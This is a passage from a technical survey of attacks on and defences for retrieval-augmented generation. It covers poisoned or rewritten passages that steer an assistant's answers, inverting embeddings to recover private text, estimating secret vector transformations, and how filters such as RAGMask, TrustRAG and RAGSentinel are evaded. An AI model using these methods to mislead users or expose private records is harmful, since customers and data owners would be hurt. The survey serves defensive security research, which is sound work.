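Some guarantees against inserted passages also extend to modified ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that limits the influence of a few bad passages. It treats a modified passage as one removal followed by one insertion. With six passages, one of them bad, there are 6 cases to check for insertion and 6 × 6 = 36 for modification. Allowing modification can weaken the guarantee but cannot strengthen it, because an inserted text pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, while a modification can destroy the only passage that gives the correct interval.

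*PRA-RAG* (2026) has a similar condition. It considers every possible set of n passages out of the K in the prompt, and requires that more than half of these sets contain no bad passage. If at most ε passages are bad, this means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten passages and sets of two, the condition holds for two bad passages, which leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but not for three, which leave 21. It makes no difference how the passages became bad. But *PRA-RAG* justifies its limit on ε by the cost of poisoning a database heavily, and an intruder in the cache can rewrite ten passages as easily as one. The guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to this attacker.

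Most findings about retrieval do not apply when an attacker can alter stored vectors or retrieved passages. Replacing E5 with all-mpnet made it harder for GASLITE to find a text with the right vector, but an attacker who can write vectors does not need to find one. Such an attacker also has no reason to copy the question into the text or add gibberish, so filters that look for either will miss the attack. A low retrieval rate in an insertion-only study does not mean a system is safe if the attacker can rewrite whatever the retriever returns.

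Results for intake checks cover text only until it enters the corpus. *TriShieldRAG* assumes that the attacker cannot change the embeddings or the defence, and its Ingest Guard checks documents only as they arrive. A moderator who approved the five-year interval would likewise have no role in what happens to it in the cache.

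## Can the host of the vector store read the documents if the encoder is public?

A database host can also try to read the documents behind the vectors without changing the vectors. Security researchers call such a host honest-but-curious. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) describes one that follows the protocol but looks for readable information in everything it stores and every query it processes. Signatures and hashes do not protect against this host because it changes nothing.

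If the boiler company stores its text next to the vectors, the host can read the text, whichever encoder the company uses. The question is harder if the company keeps the text on its own server and sends the host only vectors and record numbers. The host then returns the numbers of the closest records, and the company looks up the passages itself. The forum and the manuals are public, but the staff wiki and the old support tickets, which contain customers' names and addresses, are not. *Spruce* (2026) points out that the host also receives the vector of every question.

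### From a vector back to text

A host with a copy of the encoder can test guesses about the stored text by encoding a sentence and checking whether any stored vector matches. Embedding inversion automates this search and tries to reconstruct a text from its vector.

Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, as Seputis, Li and colleagues recount in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which recovers sentences in four steps:

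1. A language model trained for the encoder in question turns the vector into a first guess.
2. The attacker encodes the guess.
3. Another model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the similarity stops rising.

The attacker also needs many texts paired with their vectors to train the two models. *ALGEN* (2025) puts the number at one to five million pairs and describes this requirement as data leakage. If the encoder is public, no data has to leak, because the attacker can create the pairs by encoding any collection of web pages on their own computer.

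In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Seputis and colleagues reproduced the main results with the published models and also recovered some passwords, but found the method sensitive to text length. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two commercial encoders and one that anyone can download. They tested it on 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

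| Encoder | Access | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI's API | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed | Mistral's API | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | Free download | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are not comparable with the 92%, because the texts were different and the attack stopped after five corrections. The downloadable encoder did best, but three encoders with one training run each are weak evidence about public encoders in general. The health-related texts may have been easy because many began with the same phrases. The inexact reconstructions were usually close in meaning, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often they preserved names or numbers, the details that would matter in a support ticket.

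A paragraph from the wiki is much longer than the 80 characters tested, so it is probably harder to recover exactly. Customers' questions are close to that length. Raelijohn and colleagues note that people type private details into such systems, including medical conditions, so the questions may be more exposed than the documents.

A host that only wants the gist of a text needs less preparation, because it doesn't need a new model for each encoder. The ZSInvert method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the key information in a text from its embedding, and works with any encoder the attacker can query.

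### Hiding the encoder from the host

All these attacks use the encoder, so the company might choose not to tell the host which encoder it uses. The host would probably identify it anyway. The number of dimensions in the vectors narrows the choice, and the host can encode a page of a public manual with each remaining candidate and look for a matching vector in the database. If the company had privately fine-tuned its encoder, no public candidate would produce an exact match. An outsider would have to identify the encoder through queries.

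Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, show that an attacker may not need the original encoder at all. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the vector space of a known one. It relies on the idea that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, even though the numbers differ. The attacker has a large set of vectors from each encoder, made from different texts, and trains a network to meet three conditions:

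- The translated vectors look like genuine vectors from the known encoder.
- Translating a vector there and back returns it to where it started.
- Texts keep their similarities to one another.

Jha and colleagues used a million vectors from each encoder, then translated vectors of unseen texts and looked for the correct counterpart among 8,192 candidates. For Wikipedia-based text, the correct counterpart was the closest candidate 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of text encoders. For medical records, the range was 1–100%, and only a pair of closely related encoders reached 100%.

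ZSInvert was used to reconstruct the text of 50 Enron emails from their translated vectors. With the best pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. Output could meet this standard without being an accurate reconstruction. For example, an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

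The method also needs a lot of vectors. In a test with one pair of encoders, the correct counterpart ranked first 92% of the time with a million vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The boiler company has 20,000 chunks, so a private encoder might still protect it from this version of the attack, though a company with millions of chunks couldn't rely on that protection.

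### Storing vectors under a secret transformation

Another option is to change the vectors before the host sees them. Seputis and colleagues found that vec2text became less accurate when they added random noise or stored each number in 8 bits. But they used inversion models trained on ordinary vectors, so their attacker did not adapt to these changes. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) studies an attacker who expects noise and trains a model to remove it before reconstructing the text.

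Multiplying every vector by a secret number is no use, because the host can scale all the vectors back to length 1, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out. A secret rotation is more promising. If R is a rotation matrix, then

(R e_q) · (R e_d) = e_q · e_d

so the host can rank passages correctly without ever receiving the original vectors. Take the three passages used earlier to explain cosine similarity, and let the secret be a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The question (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4).

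| Passage | Original vector | Stored vector | Dot product with the question, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 24 |
| Supplier manual | (24, 7) | (−7, 24) | 117 |
| Refund rules, staff wiki | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 6 |

An inversion model trained on ordinary vectors would decode (−2, 0) into unrelated text. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) proposes a related scheme for protecting queries, in which the user's local encoder and a secret mapping to the provider's vector space act as the key. It argues that a provider guessing at random has a negligible chance of finding the mapping. This argument does not cover an attacker who can learn the mapping from examples.

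### Each known text is a clue to the key

The forum post and the manual are public. The host can encode both with the public encoder, and if it knows which stored vectors belong to them, it has two examples of what the key does. Call the columns of the unknown 2 × 2 matrix a and b. Then

3a + 4b = (−4, 3)

24a + 7b = (−7, 24)

The solution from the two public texts is a = (0, 1) and b = (−1, 0), which is the quarter turn. The host then reverses the turn on the wiki's stored vector (−2, 0) and gets (0, 2), the original vector of the private refund rules.

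MiniLM-L6 vectors have 384 numbers, so a secret matrix M for them has 384 × 384 = 147,456 unknown entries. If e is the original vector of a known text and v is its stored form, then

v = M e

Each such pair gives 384 equations, one for each number in v. With 384 pairs, the host can write the original vectors as the columns of a matrix X and the stored ones as the columns of a matrix V:

V = M X, and therefore M = V X⁻¹

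X has an inverse if its columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The host can then recover the original of any other stored vector v as M⁻¹v, however randomly the company chose M.

With a public encoder, the host learns something about the key from every text it can match to a record. For example, a record that appears a few minutes after a new forum post probably belongs to that post. If the encoder were private, the host would know the text but not e, so it could not write the equation.

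Fewer pairs may be enough in practice, because a collection's vectors are not spread evenly over all 384 directions. Kurilenko tested a single secret rotation of e5-small vectors shortened to 192 numbers. The attacker estimated the rotation from known pairs, then tried to match the recovered vectors to the originals. In a separate test, the attacker searched for 500 protected paragraphs in a reference collection of those paragraphs and 100,000 others.

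| Known pairs | Correct vector ranked first among 10,000 | Correct paragraph ranked first among 100,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 192 | 100% | 100% |

The paragraph search works only for text that the attacker already has from another source. With it, the host could learn that a leaked document is in the company's collection, but could not read an unpublished wiki page. When Kurilenko removed the 500 paragraphs from the reference collection, the closest remaining ones shared almost no words with them. A ready-made vec2text model reconstructed no document exactly. It did hardly better on unprotected vectors, so this failure is not evidence that the rotation works.

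### Recovering vectors and forging queries

Some companies want to use such transformations for access control as well. Each group of documents has its own secret key, and a trusted server transforms an employee's question with the keys that employee may use. A support agent's question then matches the support documents but not the personnel files. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested this idea against two adversaries who both know the public encoder:

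- The curious provider sees the transformed vectors but has no keys or original vectors.
- The curious user has access to one group of documents and, by colluding with the provider, obtains a limited number of known pairs from another.

The researchers tested three published mechanisms using the original developers' code. Trans-RAG rotates each group's vectors differently, then adds noise and a slight nonlinear distortion. Key-parametrised augmentation uses the same rotation for every group and attaches a group marker to each vector. Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) uses a secret key to rearrange and scale the numbers in each vector, and adds noise. They also tested Trans-RAG combined with the augmentation.

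All of the mechanisms kept the groups apart, so no test question returned a document that the user was not allowed to see. Without protection, every question returned at least one.

The curious user then estimated the transformation by least squares, which finds the matrix that best fits the known pairs. The target group had 3,500 medical documents, and Nouyep and colleagues tested the estimate on 300 other questions. They counted the attack as successful when at least 80% of the top ten results matched those from the true transformation. The table gives the number of pairs needed for success with three public encoders, whose vectors have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

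| Mechanism | Pairs to recover vectors (384 / 768 / 1,024) | Pairs to forge queries (384 / 768 / 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |
| Key-parametrised augmentation | 300 / 200 / 300 | 300 / 200 / 300 |
| DCPE | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with augmentation | 200 / 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |

With unprotected 384-number vectors, the same procedure also needed 300 pairs, so the transformations added almost nothing to the number of pairs required. The figure can be below 384 because 80% agreement does not require the exact matrix. Longer vectors gave little extra protection either. For the three encoders, 159, 182 and 291 directions held 90% of the variation, far fewer than the full length. The experiment used one sample and steps of at least 100 pairs, so a difference between 200 and 300 means little. It also recovered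 vectors, not text. A host would still have to run an inversion attack on them, and the noise in Trans-RAG and DCPE might make the reconstructed text worse.

To forge a query, the curious user transforms a question with the estimated key of a group they aren't allowed to search and sends it directly to the database, bypassing the company's server. This usually takes more pairs because the transformed question has to match genuine stored vectors. The augmentation is an exception because its rotation is the same for every group. The user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to see, and then needs only one pair from the forbidden group.

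Even without any pairs, the provider could use a standard clustering method to sort the transformed vectors into their groups almost perfectly (the score was 0.97–1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The boiler company's host could therefore estimate how many records were personnel files, if it could guess which cluster held them, but it could not tell what the files contained.

### An attacker who reads and writes

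Nouyep and colleagues exclude malicious document insertion and index tampering. Most poisoning studies do the reverse, letting the attacker insert documents but not read the stored vectors. Neither approach covers a forum member who works with the host. The member could post a few hundred short texts, and the host could match each one to the record that appeared after the next crawl. These pairs would be enough to estimate the key for the forum's part of the database.

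The boiler company's host can read the manuals and the forum, so assuming that it has known pairs is less demanding than usual. Nouyep and colleagues present this assumption as demanding, since a provider does not normally have any such pairs. The company should at least use different keys for public and private documents, so that forum posts reveal nothing about the key for the wiki. This would not help much with the key-parametrised augmentation, because the rotation is shared.

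Kurilenko gives each cluster of similar documents its own key for most of the vector. With 256 clusters, an attacker needed 8,192 known pairs spread over the collection to match at least 90% of the protected parts to their originals, compared with 32 pairs when there was one key. But a short section of each vector stays outside the secret rotations, and an attacker with an overlapping reference collection can still use it to identify documents.

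Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys from time to time and having the trusted server authenticate each transformed query so that the database rejects forged ones. However, old pairs may still help the host after the keys change. In Kurilenko's scheme, changing the keys did not alter the unprotected section or the length of the rest, which was enough to match at least 99.96% of the surviving records to their earlier versions. A host that had already linked a record to a forum post could then use that post as a clue to the new key.

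Stronger protection makes search slower or far less accurate. Kurilenko also tested homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute similarity scores without seeing the question's vector or the scores. Scoring 128 candidates typically took between 2.4 and 3.0 seconds and returned about 30 MB of data, and the server could still see which records the client asked about. Adding enough noise for a strict mathematical privacy guarantee (differential privacy with ε = 1) reduced ranking quality to 0.011 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect, while unprotected vectors scored between about 0.3 and 0.7.

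A cheaper option for the boiler company is to keep the index on its own server, without a host. At four bytes per number, its 20,000 vectors take up about 31 MB.

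## Can the system tolerate malicious documents that were admitted?

Suppose the valve post is already in the index, with its text unaltered and its vector correct. The company can still try to keep it out of the prompt, or let it in and limit its effect on the answer. Each defence relies on an assumption about the attacker, for example that the post ranks well only because of a few odd words, or that most of the other passages contradict it. An attacker who violates the assumption can often get past the defence.

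### Matches that depend on a few words

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two defences against an attacker who adds text to an irrelevant document to make it rank well. RAGPart changes how the system indexes documents:

1. It cuts each document into fragments and encodes each fragment separately.
2. It averages the vectors of every possible combination of, say, three fragments, so each document gets several vectors.
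3. It searches once for each combination, which gives several lists of top documents.
4. It passes on the documents that appear in the most lists.

With five fragments in combinations of three, each document has ten vectors. If the attacker's text is in two of the fragments, nine of the ten combinations contain some of it. Averaging dilutes the text, so Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a combination misleads the search only if it contains at least two altered fragments. The number of such combinations is

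C(5, 3) − C(3, 3) − 2 × C(3, 2) = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3

which is fewer than half, so the genuine documents win. With three altered fragments the number rises to seven, and the guarantee fails. It therefore offers nothing against the valve post, because the forum member wrote every fragment of it.

RAGMask works when a question arrives:

1. It retrieves more candidates than the system needs.
2. It hides a short stretch of each candidate at a time and measures the similarity to the question again.
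3. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, it deletes that stretch.
4. It ranks the shortened candidates again and keeps the best.

The researchers tested both defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, on two datasets with four encoders and four attacks. On average, both reduced the retrieval of malicious documents in every attack, including two whose readable text got past paraphrasing and perplexity filters. RAGPart blocked slightly more malicious documents, and RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches. The tests measured only retrieval, not the system's answers.

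RAGPart mostly requires more storage. The boiler company's 20,000 chunks would need 200,000 vectors, or about 310 MB with MiniLM-L6. RAGMask instead adds processing time to each question. Hiding eight tokens at a time in a 128-token passage takes 16 encoder runs, so 20 candidates would take 320 runs per question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false statement that is close in meaning to the question, such as a claim that the capital of France is Berlin. They argue that no retrieval-stage defence can, because encoders measure what a text is about, not whether it is true.

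Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, also look for fragile matches, but leave the text unchanged:

1. The system disturbs each candidate about 20 times by randomly hiding words and switching off parts of the encoder.
2. Each time, it computes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the encoder's parameters. This response is a gradient.
3. It checks whether the gradients agree with each other.
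4. It lowers the scores of candidates whose gradients disagree, mainly those near the top, and ranks the candidates again.

One measure of agreement over R runs with gradients g_r is

Rep = ‖(1/R) Σ_r g_r‖ / √((1/R) Σ_r ‖g_r‖²)

Rep is 1 if two runs both give (1, 0), and about 0.71 if they give (1, 0) and (0, 1). The defender needs an encoder's weights to compute the gradients, so a public encoder helps the defender here as well as the attacker. If the deployed encoder is private, the defender can use a surrogate.

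ProGRank reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 76–91%, depending on the dataset, to zero, as judged by a language model. However, only 38–45% of the answers were correct with ProGRank. On clean questions, the F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 0.44 to 0.30, while exact matches on NQ rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, a gain well within the reported variation. Answering took an average of 4.7 seconds per question.

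These tests used only 50 genuine passages per question, and all three attacks used gradients to optimise their wording, which is the kind of manipulation ProGRank is designed to detect. A valve post that simply opens with the customer's question might match it robustly. When Yin and colleagues designed attacks to evade ProGRank, the judged success rate was only 1.6–3.4%. This is encouraging, but the test needs repeating on a full collection.

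### Attacks on vector search alone

An attacker who optimises a text for the encoder may neglect ordinary keywords. Thornton tests a hybrid search that combines vector similarity with BM25, a standard keyword score that rewards passages for containing the question's words, especially the rare ones:

score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

Here v is the vector score and b is the keyword score, both rescaled between 0 and 1 for each question. Lowering α gives the keyword score more weight.

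The main test used Thornton's two-document attack on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks without hybrid search and in none with it, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Thornton then optimised the documents for both scores at once, and both documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks. Some also appeared for harmless questions, where an operator might notice them. Counting only attacks that stayed mostly hidden, 20–44% succeeded. Thornton compares this with 38% for vector search and concludes that hybrid search makes attacks considerably harder. But the 38% includes attacks that did not stay hidden, and without them the vector search rate was 6%. The second test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the figures are not directly comparable, and they do not show that hybrid search hinders an attacker who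 prepares for it. The attacker also did best at α = 0.3, which is within the range Thornton recommends (0.5 or less).

The results also depend on the collection. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents from the original attack reached the top five in all 25 trials with every setting. Thornton did not measure how hybrid search affects ordinary retrieval quality. The main weakness for the boiler company is that the valve post could begin with the customer's question, in which case it would contain all the keywords and probably rank well on both scores.

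### Malicious passages that resemble one another

*TrustRAG*, a filter unrelated to the blockchain design of the same name, starts from the observation that several texts written for the same purpose tend to have similar vectors. It has two stages:

1. A clustering method divides the retrieved passages into two groups. The filter removes a suspiciously tight group, but first checks how many words its members share, so that it does not throw out genuine passages along with a single malicious one.
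2. The language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

The table shows attack success rates on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages.

| Malicious passages | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
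| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single malicious document because there are no similar ones to group it with. The second stage handles this case by drawing on what the model learned in training. Even when all five passages were malicious, the system answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from the model. This stage should help the boiler company much less, since its boilers' service intervals are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

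On clean NQ questions, accuracy rose from 71% to 82%, again probably because the model could use its own knowledge. The full method took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

### The majority assumption

RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, much like a vote. A malicious passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it, so the attacker's influence is limited whatever the passage contains, provided there are few enough malicious passages.

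Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the valve. Some say five years, the malicious ones say ten, and the rest give no interval.

| Malicious: "ten years" | Benign: "five years" | Benign: no interval | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | Five years |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Ten years |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Ten years |

In the third row, the malicious passages are a minority of the ten but still determine the system's answer, because only two of the benign ones answer the question. This may be common. *TrustRAG* cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the right answer.

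The outcome therefore depends on how many documents the attacker can insert. An attacker limited to one document, as in *DenialRAG*, loses to any two benign passages that agree. Defeating the five texts in *PoisonedRAG* takes six benign passages, and a forum member can write five posts in an afternoon. Retrieving 20 passages instead of ten would help only if the extra ones also gave the right interval. If only one manual gives that interval, the attacker needs only two posts to win.

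The tests in *TrustRAG* confirm this. With RobustRAG, attacks succeeded on 27% of NQ questions when one of the five passages was malicious, 46% when two were and 63% when three were. On clean questions, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% on NQ and from 71% to 54% on HotpotQA, where an answer often combines several documents. It also called the language model 11 times per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG.

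#### A vote among models

The two later layers of *TriShieldRAG* also rely on a majority. One reranks the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the other asks three language models from different companies and looks for agreement. The researchers first calculated that these layers would work as long as fewer than half of the passages were malicious. The measured limits were 21%, 25% and 56% in three collections. One malicious passage in five is already 20%, and at that level the attack succeeded for 13% of questions. With two, it succeeded for 42%.

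The three models come from different companies but read the same passages, so the same falsehood can mislead all of them. In one test, agreement between them reached 0.96 (where 1 is unanimous) while the attack succeeded for almost 99% of questions. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been most confident when the answers were least accurate. RobustRAG avoids this problem by processing the passages separately instead of adding more models.

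#### A certificate with conditions

*RAGSentinel* looks for a majority among the passages' effects on a model, without asking for answers. It uses a surrogate encoder, separate from the one that searches the index:

1. The surrogate reads the question alone, then the question with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is a vector that represents the passage's effect.
2. The filter keeps the parts of these vectors that react most, shortens unusually long ones, and subtracts their average, which mostly reflects the shared subject.
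3. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.
4. It scores each passage by its distance from this median and from its nearest neighbours, removes the outliers, and passes at most half of the passages to the language model.

The median matters because a few extreme values barely move it. If seven benign passages lie at 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a line and three malicious ones lie at 50, their average is 16.4, but any point between 2 and 3 is a median. If five of the ten passages were malicious and lay at 50, the median could be anywhere between the two groups.

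The paper proves that the filter removes every malicious passage if fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the benign ones lie close together, and the malicious ones lie far from the benign ones. An operator cannot check the last two conditions without knowing which passages are malicious.

The conditions are also strict. After step 2 subtracts the average, the ten vectors sum to zero. If one passage is malicious, with vector z_m, the average of the nine benign vectors is −z_m / 9. The proof requires the length of this average to be more than 1.25 times Δ, the greatest distance between any two benign vectors. It follows that

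‖z_m‖ > 9 × 1.25 × Δ = 11.25 Δ

The benign passages would have to affect the surrogate in almost exactly the same way, which seems unlikely when some of them do not answer the question. The certificate is mathematically correct, but the experiments are better evidence of the filter's practical value.

With one malicious passage out of ten, RAGSentinel reduced the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack on NQ from 38% to 3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 78% to 71% on NQ and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA. With Mistral 7B, clean accuracy on MS MARCO did not change. Answering took about one second, twice as long as without a defence. With two malicious passages, the attack succeeded for less than 14% of questions. With four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, so the filter failed slightly before malicious passages made up half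 of the ten.

### Sources that confirm one another

*Cordon-MAS* starts from the finding that a language model may notice a contradiction and repeat the false claim anyway. When the researchers told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%. Their system therefore keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four steps, each with limited access:

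1. An extractor reads the passages and turns them into short claims, such as "valve, replacement interval, ten years", with a note of the source.
2. An auditor compares the claims without seeing the original text, and rejects the risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A writer composes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor's risk score for a claim c is

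R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

I measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same thing that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with a score above 0.65.

If one forum post says ten years and no other document supports it, its S is 0. With an influence of 0.9, its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. But a true interval that appears in only one manual would get the same score. If five posts say ten years and the manual says five, the manual has no support, but each post is supported by four of the other five documents. Each post's S is then 0.8, so even with an influence of 0.9 its risk is 0.18 and the auditor accepts it.

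In tests on five datasets with one malicious document per question, the average attack success rate fell from 27.5% to 2.1%. But when several malicious documents supported one another, 63% of the attacks got through the whole system. The single-document rate on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was also 2% for one sample of questions and 26.5% for another.

The system answered 60% of clean questions and declined the rest. Its answers were correct 78–86% of the time, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for ordinary RAG. The boiler company might accept this many refusals on gas safety questions, where a refusal sends the customer to an engineer, but probably not on questions about opening hours. Each question also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

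### Why a good ranking is not a decision

Filters usually give each passage a suspicion score and block those that score above a threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, which measures how well these scores rank malicious passages above genuine ones and does not depend on the threshold.

Suppose a filter blocks passages that score above 0.5. Four genuine passages score between 0.01 and 0.04, and two malicious ones score 0.95 and 0.97. The AUC is 1, and the filter blocks both malicious passages. The attacker then rewrites them so that they score 0.2 and 0.3. They still score higher than every genuine passage, so the AUC is still 1, but the filter now blocks neither of them.

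Kumar and Sahaym found this pattern in real filters. They used shuffled words to pad malicious medical texts to the length of the genuine documents, which were longer. Before the padding, a filter they had trained themselves missed none of the malicious texts. Afterward it missed 98.6%, although its AUC was still 0.953. *TrustRAG*'s clustering stage went from missing none to missing 82.7%. Both filters had apparently depended on length, which an attacker can easily change.

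The trained filter's ranking was still useful, so a lower threshold would have recovered part of the loss. At a threshold that blocks 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1% of the padded texts. But the operator has to choose the threshold without knowing what the next attack will look like, and lower thresholds block more genuine passages. If a filter blocks each genuine passage independently with 5% probability, a question with ten genuine passages loses at least one 40% of the time.

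Some published filters block far more genuine passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the clustering stage removed 24% of them, and a filter that looks for contradictions removed 42%. If a filter gets worse at ranking malicious passages above genuine ones, changing its threshold can't fix that. For example, deleting the copied question from the texts of *PoisonedRAG* lowered the AUC of the filter RAGuard from 0.953 to 0.758.

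These problems are often hard to see in published evaluations. Of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym examined, 12 did not report how many genuine passages the filter blocked at its chosen threshold. In another case, the malicious texts had 119–162 words while every genuine chunk had exactly 100, so counting words gave an AUC of 0.999. Kumar and Sahaym suggest checking for such clues before testing any filter. Their two measures, the presence of the copied question and the difference in length, are a rough guide at best, since they pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

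### Comparing defences

Researchers often test the same older defences, so their results can be compared. The table shows attack success rates on NQ with one malicious document per question. The last column is for the defence each paper proposes.

| Tests in | Attack and retrieved passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | Own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrustRAG* | *PoisonedRAG*, five | 73% | 27% | 9% | 9% |
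| *RAGSentinel* | *PoisonedRAG*, ten | 38% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| *Cordon-MAS* | Confundo, ten | 8.2% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 0% |

The lowest figure in each row belongs to the researchers' own defence, which they may have tuned more carefully than the other defences or tested under conditions that suit it. TrustRAG looks strong in the first two rows but useless in the third, where the attack and language model were different. The contrast is clearer on SciFact, where Confundo succeeded for 62% of questions without a defence and 60% with TrustRAG.

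According to Thornton, RAG Security Bench (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five datasets and found that combinations of defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk. Kumar and Sahaym report that the benchmark's malicious texts contained the exact target question, which could help a filter detect them.

Changing the architecture or the language model helps only partly. In the *Cordon-MAS* tests, a system in which several models debate the answer let 16.8% of attacks succeed on average, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. Greater capability alone did not make a model safer. Without a defence, GPT-4o endorsed the false claim for 52% of SciFact questions, and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B did so for 38%. When Thornton placed both malicious documents in the prompts of five models, the number of successful attacks out of 15 ranged from 7 (GPT-5.3) to 14 (Llama 4).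 The automatic test may overcount successes. It recorded nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a separate judge found a safety violation in only one of the model's 15 answers.

#### Attackers who knew the encoder and the defence

Few of these tests included an attacker who had the encoder's weights and had read the paper about the defence.

| Defence | Knew the encoder | Knew the defence | Outcome |
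|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Yes | No attack tuned against them | Fewer malicious documents retrieved |
| ProGRank | Yes | Yes | 1.6–3.4% success, with 50 genuine passages per question |
| Hybrid search | Only a substitute | Yes | Both documents retrieved in all 25 attacks |
| TrustRAG | Allowed by the threat model | Varied texts, not tuned against the clustering | 1–9% success on NQ with Mistral |
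| RAGSentinel | Type of retriever, but not the surrogate | Yes | Success rose from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA |
| Cordon-MAS | Type of retriever, but not the weights | Yes | 63% of attacks with several agreeing documents got through |
| TriShieldRAG | No | Yes, the first layer | 62% success, compared with 56% undefended |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | Only a substitute | Yes | 97.7% of malicious documents got through |

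ProGRank is the only defence here that withstood an attacker with both kinds of knowledge, though the test was small. RAGSentinel's result depends on keeping the surrogate encoder secret. By default that encoder is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, and the paper leaves defending against an attacker with direct access to it as an open problem. An attacker could reasonably try the few most popular encoders.

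### Tracing a wrong answer and removing its source

If a customer reports that the assistant recommended a ten-year interval, the company can look for the document responsible. The search is much easier if the company has recorded which passages, and which versions of them, went into each prompt. An engineer could then read ten passages instead of searching 20,000.

One simple test is to ask the question again several times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the answer changes to five years when the forum post is left out, the post probably caused the original answer. The test fails when five posts make the same claim, because leaving out any one of them still leaves four. The company would then have to leave out groups of similar passages.

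*TriShieldRAG* describes RAGForensics, a method in which a language model guides a repeated search for malicious texts already in the corpus. The search starts only once somebody suspects an attack, so it complements a filter but cannot replace one. Its published tests used malicious texts that contained the target question, as did those of RAGOrigin, a later tracing method tested on 15 attacks. Kumar and Sahaym found the question in all 500 of RAGOrigin's malicious texts and in none of 9,500 genuine ones, so a program that only searched for the question would have separated them perfectly. Tests on malicious texts that omit the question would better show how well tracing works on an ordinary-looking post.

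To remove the valve post, the company has to delete all its chunks and vectors, along with any older versions the software kept. It also has to stop the crawler from collecting the page again, and should check what else the same account has written. If a new edition of a manual introduced the error, deleting that edition leaves the assistant with no interval, so the company also has to restore the old one.

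Somebody should check each complaint before deleting a document, because a forum member could report the correct manual as wrong to get it blocked. Kumar and Sahaym list getting honest documents blocked among an attacker's possible goals. Removing a malicious document also comes too late for customers who have already read the false interval, and the company can warn them only if it kept a record of who asked.
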